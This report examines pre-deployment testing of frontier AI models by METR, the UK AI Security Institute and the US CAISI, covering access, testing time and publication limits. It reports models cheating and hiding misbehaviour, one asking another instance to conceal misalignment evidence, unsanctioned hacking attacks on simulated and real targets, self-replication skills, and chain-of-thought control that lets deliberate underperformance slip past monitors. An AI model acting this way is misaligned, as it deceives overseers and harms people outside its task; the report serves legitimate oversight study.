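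The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The other 26 lengths are estimates. If those estimates are too high, the horizons that depend on them will be too high as well.

Statistical choices that hardly mattered for weaker models matter more for stronger ones. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following its data too closely. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. Understanding AI, a newsletter, noted that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR has described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

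METR's policy is to publish a time horizon for a public model once it has an estimate it can stand behind. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the last update logged on METR's page as of October 6 was from May 8, when METR added Mythos Preview. The gap may mean that METR lacked such estimates for newer models, but METR also has limited staff and skips some models. Similar trouble with estimation has appeared in a different suite, which measures how well models do without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a LessWrong post, reports that Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the suite's 37 benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5.

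METR has been building longer tasks, but calibrating them takes a lot of skilled work. Timing three people on each of twenty 40-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours, nearly as many as METR spent timing people for its entire original study.

### The evidence METR used instead

METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it and the long-term trend in AI capabilities led METR to believe that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

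That only rules out Critical if the state of the art was itself below Critical. METR had reason to think it was. Earlier in 2026 it had studied the agents leading companies used internally, and its *Progress Report March* (2026) describes them as significantly weaker at strategic judgment than at work whose results are easy to verify.

The two grounds themselves are weaker. A trend predicts what the next model will be like if nothing unusual has happened, so it cannot reveal whether something unusual has. Benchmark scores can, but these came from OpenAI, whose claim METR was checking, and METR's summary doesn't name the benchmarks. One published OpenAI figure shows a sizable advance. Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on the company's own index of self-improvement tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. METR does not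 mention the index.

This evidence may well be enough for the Critical threshold. A model that could do all of OpenAI's research would be such an enormous jump in capability that OpenAI would have had to misreport many scores by a lot to hide it.

OpenAI's own claim was stronger, however. It placed Sol below High, the level at which a model is worth as much to each researcher as a capable mid-career engineer. METR gave no opinion on whether Sol reached High, and its verdict would also be true of a model well past High that could not fully automate research. OpenAI summarizes METR's test in the part of the system card that supports the "below High" rating, where a hurried reader could mistake it for outside confirmation. OpenAI based that rating on five research evaluations of its own, and METR does not report rerunning any of them.

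The summary correctly reports the most important point, that METR did not trust the time horizon, but it omits all three figures. It also attributes METR's verdict to other evaluation results and incident reports from OpenAI, whereas METR cites the benchmark scores and the trend. METR used the incident reports mainly for a separate question, whether OpenAI would notice if a model were dangerously misaligned.

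Sol cheated and concealed misbehavior fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents, which the company then shared. This somewhat reassured METR that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies, such as a model systematically seeking power. If future models misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.

This makes sense if the question is how well OpenAI can detect misbehavior. But catching clumsy cheating is limited evidence that OpenAI would catch careful deception, since careful cases would not turn up in the incident reports. In one incident, the model tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR says ordinary pre-deployment testing cannot settle the matter, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

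### OpenAI's approval of the text

METR did the work under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post. METR and OpenAI informally agreed that the review was for confidential information, not conclusions about risk. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. It was free to publish any part of the evaluation that depended only on public information.

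OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. This right probably covered METR's main verdict, because the verdict relied partly on scores that OpenAI had shared. METR therefore warns against reading the test as "robust formal oversight or accountability" that the public can rely on.

OpenAI's right to block publication matters even if the company would never have used it, because a reader who sees a favorable verdict can't tell whether OpenAI would have allowed an unfavorable one to be published. METR defends the arrangement as a way to try out the mechanics of outside evaluation without the added friction of formal oversight, and thinks it reasonable for developers to check that a report doesn't reveal technical secrets.

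A favorable verdict also goes out of date when the developer releases a new version of the model. METR tested Sol before August 2026, when OpenAI released another version under the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* distinguishes the two versions only by their month of release. OpenAI again placed the new version below High.

### Days and weeks

METR's summary of the Sol test does not say how long the evaluators had. For earlier models, the blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the published figures, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the results. Many reports give no duration, so the list may not be representative. These are the entries for METR:

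| Model | Release | METR's time with it |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | about a week |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | two weeks |

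The two figures for o3 agree if OpenAI was counting working days. For GPT-5, METR received its first checkpoint on July 10, four weeks before the release on August 7. METR shared preliminary results on August 1, which left OpenAI six days to act on anything alarming.

A time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, even though the runs should take about a day. METR spends the rest of the time dealing with access problems, broken infrastructure and faulty tasks, and reviewing suspected cheating. An evaluator with only a week therefore has no spare time to fix problems or make a second attempt with different prompts.

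Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming, received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, twelve days before Anthropic released the model on February 5. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected that developing the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time. Anthropic printed this reason in its system card, which made Apollo's decision more useful to readers than a hasty assessment would have been.

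With GPT-5, METR had more time and also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about the model and its testing. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements and monitoring results were not misleading. The questionnaire for Sol served a similar purpose. METR could not test most of OpenAI's answers, so their accuracy depends on OpenAI's honesty and its knowledge of its own systems. The answers still put specific statements on record, which someone could later show to be false.

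### Proposed minimum standards

Evaluators and researchers have tried to define how much access is enough. AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. METR's staff helped to write it, according to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), so evaluators who want more access had a part in it. Under the standard, evaluators should have enough technical access to assess whatever characteristic they are evaluating. According to the standard, they often need at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for substantially novel systems.

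The same figure appears in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, under which developers that sign it promise external evaluators "appropriate" access. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and methods, but does not spell out what appropriate access to the model itself would be. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, try to fill that gap with three access levels:

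- **AL1**, which they consider the minimum under the code, is black-box access. Evaluators can query the model and read its output and chain of thought. They also get several checkpoints, a version without safety training, the ability to turn off input and output filters, basic information about training and testing, and 20 business days.
- **AL2** adds fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the evaluator's own data. It also adds control over how the model picks its words, the probabilities it assigns to them, and a detailed description of the developer's own evaluation methods.
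- **AL3** opens up the model's internal workings, along with full internal evaluation reports and transcripts, for more than 20 business days.

The model access METR lists for Sol falls under AL1 in this scheme. METR does not mention fine-tuning or word probabilities. Charnock and colleagues think developers could clearly provide AL2, and note that companies have already given some outsiders parts of it. They based their levels on public information, so private arrangements may give more access than they knew.

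Developers' own proposals are looser. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights. It sets no minimum number of days for assessments, and it says a version of the model with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful", whereas Charnock and colleagues include such a version in their lowest level of access.

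The Forum distinguishes between confirming a developer's evaluation and testing the model by another method. To confirm a result, an assessor reruns the developer's test, reviews its design or examines the reasoning from result to conclusion. Rerunning the test requires a near-identical model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. The Forum says replicating the specific tests would be helpful if, for example, a developer's model narrowly missed a threshold for autonomous AI research. METR tested Sol by another method, which could have produced evidence against OpenAI's conclusion but could not have revealed a wrong number in OpenAI's own research evaluations.

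OpenAI's May 2026 playbook mainly advises evaluators to report which claim their test supports, which version and settings they tested, how much compute they allowed, and how they checked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance. OpenAI also says it shares advice on getting the best performance from its models, asks for at least one baseline run in Codex, and provides reasoning traces where evaluators need them. METR and Apollo have had such traces since GPT-5. But the playbook sets no minimum testing time and doesn't commit OpenAI to providing fine-tuning or letting evaluators publish what they find.

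### The errors each kind of access helps to catch

More time mainly helps evaluators fix weak elicitation. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute that OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. The scaffold, the software around the model, can matter as much. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cybersecurity tasks when its scaffold condensed earlier work to keep the relevant parts available. Evaluators need time to discover such effects, repair faulty tasks and repeat runs. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or build scaffolds suited to the model.

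Testing a version without safeguards keeps evaluators from mistaking refusal for inability. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.4 scored 65%, or 83.8% if every refusal counted as a correct answer. Its true score is somewhere between the two, and an evaluator who has only the public version can't determine it. Refusals are probably a smaller problem in ordinary software tasks than in biology, but they could affect an autonomy evaluation that includes cybersecurity.

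The chain of thought helps to expose cheating and sandbagging. METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, which revealed many cases of cheating but suggested that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 shows why answers alone can mislead. Apollo gave the model reason to think that high scores might lead developers to remove its knowledge or block its release, and it still answered correctly. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it knew its alignment was being tested, compared with none in the control samples. The model might not behave as well in real use.

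This evidence is useful only while models reason candidly. OpenAI measures how well its models can control their own reasoning text, for example by avoiding certain words when told to. Sol succeeded in only 1.3% of reasoning chains about 5,000 tokens long, but that is more than three times the 0.4% rate of its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting doesn't. If a model has learned to hold back on certain tasks, a little further training on similar tasks may undo the habit. A sudden large improvement would suggest that the model already had the ability, since so little training could not have taught it. Charnock and colleagues therefore regard fine-tuning as a way to get a more reliable upper bound on what a model can do. Without it, METR was less able to rule out hidden abilities in Sol, although Apollo's separate test found no drop in Sol's accuracy when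 it had an incentive to answer wrongly.

A developer's staff can tell evaluators facts that testing would not reveal. METR was reassured about Sol partly because OpenAI refrains from training against the chain of thought. If a developer penalized a model in training for what it wrote there, the model could learn to hide its intentions while still acting on them, and an outside tester reading the chain of thought might see nothing wrong. The  chain of thought's value as evidence therefore depends on a statement about training that METR had to accept from OpenAI. Staff can also say whether the company's private results contradict the evaluator's. Charnock and colleagues record that OpenAI once gave METR such an assurance.

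### Why developers limit access

Developers have real security concerns. A model without safeguards would help a malicious evaluator carry out a cyberattack, and leaked details of a company's filters would help others get around them. Deeper access also creates a risk of theft. Researchers have shown that the word probabilities a model returns can reveal facts about its size and architecture, and access to a model's internal workings might let someone recover some of its parameters.

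Developers also want to keep commercial secrets. An evaluator that works with several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. The Frontier Model Forum adds that exact replication may be impossible if it would expose proprietary techniques or infrastructure that the developer cannot securely share.

Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these risks with methods other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, activity logs, reading rooms on company premises and nondisclosure agreements. Evaluators can also work through an interface without receiving the model's weights. The argument is persuasive for fine-tuning and chain-of-thought access, which developers have already given to some outsiders. It is less certain for full access to a model's internals, because no outside evaluator had yet tried this on a closed frontier model, as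 far as Charnock and colleagues could tell.

Security and secrecy do little to explain short testing periods, because if METR already has an interface to a model, another two weeks with it exposes little more. Longer testing would mostly delay the release and take more staff time to support the evaluators. One technical objection is that developers keep changing a model in the weeks before release, so an evaluator who starts earlier may test something too different from the final product. A developer could address this by giving evaluators early access to a checkpoint, then a few days with the final version to repeat the most important tests.

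METR would prefer to rely less on testing at release. After its first company-wide assessment, it said periodic reviews of a whole company were a much more promising way to judge misalignment risk than assessments of a single model at its public launch. Periodic reviews don't have to be finished by a launch date, and they can include models that a company uses only internally.

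## Pre-deployment testing by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs tests similar to METR's with far more resources. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. AISI has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts the equivalent US agency's budget at $10 million a year.

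AISI has no legal right to see a model. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give it early access under voluntary agreements. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports AI minister Kanishka Narayan's view that no other country outside the United States has access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) designs its tests in advance because the time before a release can be short. In October 2024, it said that before staff get the model, they write down the methods, the scoring rules and the kinds of claims they expect to make, and draft the results report. This also makes it harder to pick a flattering or alarming headline after seeing the results. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. A surprising result leads to another week or two of manual work,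 and a large jump in ability leads to several weeks of probing by experts. AISI called this scheme an ideal it was still working toward.

### Software tasks, self-replication and simulated workplaces

AISI's most direct autonomy test resembles METR's. Staff sort well-defined software tasks by how long they would take a human expert, then measure how often models finish them without help. In late 2023, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time on tasks longer than an hour. By mid-2025, the average success rate was 42%, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

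The task lengths are experts' estimates, as are most of the longest ones in METR's suite. The rise from 5% to 42% is therefore more reliable than the label "more than an hour", provided AISI used the same tasks throughout. The 42% can't be converted into a time horizon because the top band has no upper limit. The figure depends on how many of the tasks take 90 minutes and how many take all day.

AISI acknowledges that its tests may understate what models can do. It found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a public set of software problems, by almost 40% compared with a basic scaffold.

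A second group of tests concerns self-replication, where a model copies itself onto other computers. AISI tests the component skills separately with a benchmark called RepliBench, whose tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing a bank's identity checks. On 11 of its 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 scored under 5%, and two models scored over 60% by summer 2025. In the third quarter of 2025, the top scores for the four stages were:

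| Stage | Top score |
|---|---|
| Obtaining a model's weights | 80% |
| Obtaining computing power | 84% |
| Copying the model onto it | 46% |
| Keeping access to it | 70% |

A real attempt would need all four. If these were one model's chances at four independent steps, its chance of completing the chain would be

0.80 × 0.84 × 0.46 × 0.70 ≈ 0.22

This is only an illustration. The top scores may come from different models, so a single model might do worse, but a model that could retry failed steps would do better. More importantly, AISI's tasks are simplified versions of the real ones, and a real attempt would also have to avoid detection. An average of over 60% on the component skills therefore doesn't imply anything close to a 60% chance of self-replication.

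Besides measuring what a model can do, AISI checks whether it misbehaves without being asked to. In one set of tests, AISI asks the model to help with AI safety research inside a simulated AI company and looks for sabotage. OpenAI reports that AISI found no sabotage by GPT-6 Astra and very few refusals to help.

The capability tests also depend on the model trying. To check this, AISI ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests. It found no models reasoning about underperforming on purpose, though a few noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. But the monitor relied largely on models reasoning candidly in their chains of thought.

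That weakness matters more for newer models. AISI found that Astra could control its chain of thought as instructed in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge without getting caught. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors and nearly all of Sol's. AISI's reassuring result from 2025 is therefore weak evidence about whether Astra would underperform on purpose.

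### Figures since the Trends Report

The 42% figure describes models from mid-2025, and no AISI post up to late October 2026 is devoted to updating it. AISI's newer figures are mostly about cybersecurity, where it also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete unaided. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

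On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest hacking test so far, which simulates a company network. AISI had spent five months building the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and Sol in none.

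The test partly measures autonomy, since AISI gave the models a goal and left them to work out how to reach it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. But no human or AI defenders responded to the attacks, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The mistake probably doesn't explain the difference between the models, assuming Sol had the same advantage, but it makes the network a less convincing example of a well-defended one.

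### GPT-6 Astra in AISI's tests and in OpenAI's

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and described it in the system card as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. On September 28, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two accounts seem to conflict, so one of them may be wrong.

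Before Astra's release, AISI tested whether the model would mount a supply chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people use. With the filters that normally block hacking turned off, Astra was given a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so no real system was at risk. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

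OpenAI's most similar test also used very hard hacking problems without the usual safeguards. Its staff planted an easier target in the software surrounding the exercise, which a well-behaved model should leave alone. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. In another OpenAI test, the models ran into barriers such as "access denied" errors. Sol tried to get around them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

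The two organizations rank Sol and Astra in opposite orders. Both can be right because they measured different things. OpenAI's planted target was part of the test's own infrastructure, while AISI's simulation offered the whole internet. OpenAI trains its models not to cheat or take unauthorized actions in other tasks, and Astra may have applied that training in one setting but not the other. OpenAI's claim is also about behavior across many tests, and a model can improve overall while getting worse in one respect. AISI cautions that its tests cover only a small range of bad behavior.

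Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so some of the gap between Astra and the older models may reflect a difference in skill. But AISI reports that Astra also attempted a range of unsanctioned activities at a higher rate, which suggests that skill is not the whole explanation. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model did. An automated reply then told it to use its best judgment, which it sometimes treated as permission.

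The biggest uncertainty is whether Astra took the test environment to be real. Its chain of thought often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies. If Astra attacks only when it has recognized a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence about real use. However, AISI points out that models from other companies had, in earlier incidents, wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then acted out of scope. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's favorable results, since a model may behave better when it recognizes a test.

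OpenAI's system card includes AISI's test but gives no figures for Sol or GPT-5.5. It reports that Astra showed the behavior in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 after AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly. People deciding on September 3 whether to use Astra therefore couldn't learn from the card that its predecessor showed the behavior less often.

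The comparison may be missing because AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out and didn't have it yet. OpenAI's change log for the card runs to September 29 and has no entry for adding one.

The 12% and the 29.2% don't match either. Sixty successes in 499 runs imply a true rate of roughly 9% to 15%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference if AISI repeated the same test. AISI probably changed the setup or counted the results differently.

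AISI's finding is consistent with OpenAI's claim that Astra behaves better overall, but it shows an important exception that OpenAI's own tests had not revealed. AISI found this exception by building a new test rather than rerunning one of OpenAI's, so the finding doesn't show whether the numbers OpenAI reported are accurate.

### The incident in AISI's own testing

AISI based the simulation on recent real cases of models attacking outside software projects, and had experienced one itself. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), which Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) dates to August 4, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by Sol. The most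 serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Both of Sol's actions came from a single run, so one of its 35 runs (3%) was affected, compared with nine of Mythos 5's 43 (21%). These percentages are not reliable estimates of each model's general rate of misbehavior, because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online.

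AISI accepted part of the responsibility. It had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, both common practice in such tests, but had no system for monitoring the runs in real time. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. The prompt does not fully explain what happened, because some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

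In December 2025 a government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, stated that no model in AISI's tests showed harmful or spontaneous behavior. AISI's later incident report shows how quickly such a statement can become outdated. It also shows that a government tester can make the same kind of setup error as a developer. Outsiders know about this error because AISI disclosed it. AISI said it would work with METR on an independent review of the incident, and in October it published its own analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

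### What reaches the public

Until it published the *Trends Report* in December 2025, AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The *Trends Report* drew on tests of more than 30 models, but readers can't use it to check the autonomy claims in a company's system card. AISI identifies the leading models in its self-replication results by letter instead of name, and says it does not aim to compare particular models or developers.

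AISI publishes separate posts about named models. In late 2024, it and its US counterpart released joint pre-deployment evaluations of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its 2026 posts on named models are mostly about hacking, including evaluations of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. As of October 26, 2026, AISI's list of posts includes none devoted to how well a particular new model does AI research, the ability covered by developers' automated-research thresholds. AISI does test for this ability, and one group of tasks in the *Trends Report* consists of simplified AI research.

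Other results appear in a developer's system card. Astra's card includes a second contribution from AISI, on whether people could monitor the model's reasoning. AISI measured the difficulty of the math problems Astra could solve without writing out any reasoning, and put its time horizon at 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for Sol. It warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. AISI had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, so it made no claim about how easy the model is to monitor overall.

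OpenAI publishes the card, so it controls the final text. OpenAI doesn't state who drafted the AISI passages or whether AISI approved them. The passages contain careful disclaimers and at least one finding that OpenAI had little reason to volunteer: on long simulated hacking runs, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that OpenAI's interface was supposed to provide were missing. This suggests that AISI had some influence over the wording. But readers can't tell what either party left out, and they learned of the comparison with Sol only because AISI published its own post.

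Even a complete account of the tests would not establish that a system is safe. In its October 2024 article, AISI called the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to give confident assurance of safety. It cited the limits of elicitation and noted that some dangers are too dangerous to test directly, so evaluators have to use substitutes and then show that the substitutes are good ones. AISI also asked for much of the access that Charnock and colleagues later proposed, including fine-tuning.

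### Whether testing should be compulsory

The Labour Party's manifesto promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* reported that there was still no bill in September 2025. The article also cited polling in which three-quarters of the public wanted AISI to have statutory powers.

Ministers' main argument for the voluntary system is that it works. In August 2026 Narayan described Britain's access to models before release as "really, really unique", shared only with the United States. He said the priority was public safety, "rather than obsessing only with the mechanism", according to ITPro's *Reports*. He would consider a legal requirement if the voluntary system stopped protecting the public. The government also prefers to regulate AI according to how people use it, which its *AI Security Institute*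 (2025) factsheet contrasts with "rigid, one‑size‑fits‑all rules".

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the company's voluntary work with the two governments led to stronger safeguards against biological misuse and faster fixes for security flaws. A law could force a company to hand over a model, but it would be harder to force its engineers to be frank about how to elicit its full capabilities.

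Critics reply that developers may withdraw voluntary access when it matters most. The House of Commons committee covering business and science examined the system in *Guardrails for Growth*, which Society for Computers & Law summarizes in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Independent evaluators have no guaranteed access, and no law lets anyone compel it.

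The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent verification of safety claims and delay or prohibit a model's release. AISI would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has also called for an AI bill, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

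In the Astra case, the voluntary system worked in that AISI got the model before release, found a serious problem and eventually published the comparison. But AISI had no power to delay the release. It also has to maintain good relations with a company whose next model it wants to test, which gives it a reason to be cautious about what it publishes, though the September post is evidence that it will publish unwelcome results.

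Compulsory testing would not solve the scientific problem that AISI described in 2024. If a regulator had to certify every model as safe, it would need an assurance that evaluators may not be able to give. A power to delay releases is easier to defend on current science, because a test can reveal dangerous behavior but can't prove that a model is safe. A right of access also wouldn't guarantee that the public sees the results, unless the law also covered publication.

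The government's position has shifted somewhat since August. On October 12 it announced that it was "examining stronger legal protections", according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that would, among other things, let independent experts check how developers manage risks. He wants to pursue it through Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. For now, he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, but as of December 2026 developers can still decline.

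## Pre-deployment testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The US government also tests frontier models before release, but outsiders learn less from its tests than from Britain's. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs most of the US tests. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that by October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

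The 2025 change also altered the center's purpose. It still evaluates models, but its official duties, which Longterm Wiki copied from NIST's website, now include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping to ensure US dominance of international AI standards.

### What the agreements provide

Like its British counterpart, CAISI depends on voluntary agreements. It signed the first two with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI.

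Under the agreements, CAISI can evaluate models before public release and continue studying them afterwards. Developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies may take part, and testing can take place in classified settings.

CAISI's announcement did not disclose, for its own tests, most of the terms that mattered in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol. The public doesn't know how many days CAISI's evaluators get, whether they test the final checkpoint, whether they can read the raw chain of thought or fine-tune the model, or whether a developer can block publication. The announcement also didn't say what a developer must do if a test finds something dangerous. White House officials later told CAISI to take the announcement down, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal story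 carried by Hindustan Times.

### The joint test of o1

Before OpenAI released o1 on December 5, 2024, the US and UK institutes tested the model, including its ability to do AI research, and told OpenAI what they had found. Thirteen days after the release, they published the results in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, which covers hacking, biology, and software and AI development.

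For AI development, the US team used nine tasks from a public benchmark called MLAgentBench. In one, the model has to train a program to identify marine wildlife in undersea photographs. In another, it has to make a language model run faster. The model got ten attempts at each task, and each attempt ended after at most 100 messages or two hours of running its tools. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting program, and 100% means matching the best human result. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) give these averages in their technical report:

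| Model | Average attempt | Best of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47.7% | 81.0% |
| o1-preview | 48.7% | 78.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 48.6% | 72.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 30.0% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 55.9% |

The standard errors are between 4 and 10 points, so the top three models are indistinguishable. The comparison helps interpret o1's score, since few people could say whether 48% on MLAgentBench is alarming by itself. Because o1-preview had the same score and had been public for almost three months, o1 probably added little new danger of this kind. The right-hand column is closer to real use, because a developer automating its research can run a task ten times and keep the best result.

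The UK team chose 14 groups of tasks, more than half of them adapted from METR's. On machine-learning tasks, o1 succeeded 2% of the time, the same as the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is compatible with the US team's 48% because the US team gave partial credit for any improvement, while the UK team counted an attempt as a success only if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1, on tasks that take experts one to six hours.

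Both teams may have underestimated o1. The version they received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. They adapted their software to help it, but thought a version better suited to tools might perform better. On a UK task in which some of the tools are deliberately faulty, o1 scored 24% and its predecessor 73%, possibly because of the same problems. The teams also spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost.

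Because the institutes published scores for each task, anyone can check their arithmetic. The technical report describes nine MLAgentBench tasks, but its results table omits one, on predicting house prices, and the printed averages cover only the other eight. The web summary also puts o1's success rate on "apprentice"-level hacking tasks at 36%, while the technical report puts it at 46%. Neither discrepancy affects the main finding that o1 was roughly on par with earlier models. However, readers could not catch such discrepancies in a test whose results stay inside the government.

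The institutes were not trying to check OpenAI's own numbers. OpenAI mentioned the institutes' tests in o1's system card but said they were "not included in this report".

### Whether CAISI still tests autonomy

CAISI's more recent published work is about other abilities, chiefly hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics, though some of these tests require autonomy. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The best US models averaged 28.5 steps. A model that can do this can clearly work for a long time without help, but the test shows little about whether it could design a better training method.

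Developers' documents suggest the same priorities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) lists CAISI's tests under biology and cybersecurity. Its section on AI self-improvement lists four evaluations but no outside tester. An earlier Anthropic system card lists red teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous behavior) with CAISI next to its virology tests, but lists nothing from CAISI under autonomy. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) has no heading for CAISI. Anthropic placed that model below its automated-research threshold because the model did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation.

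CAISI publishes little, so it may well test in private whether models can automate AI research. But judging by the public evidence, its priorities are hacking and biological and chemical weapons.

### Forty evaluations and one worked example

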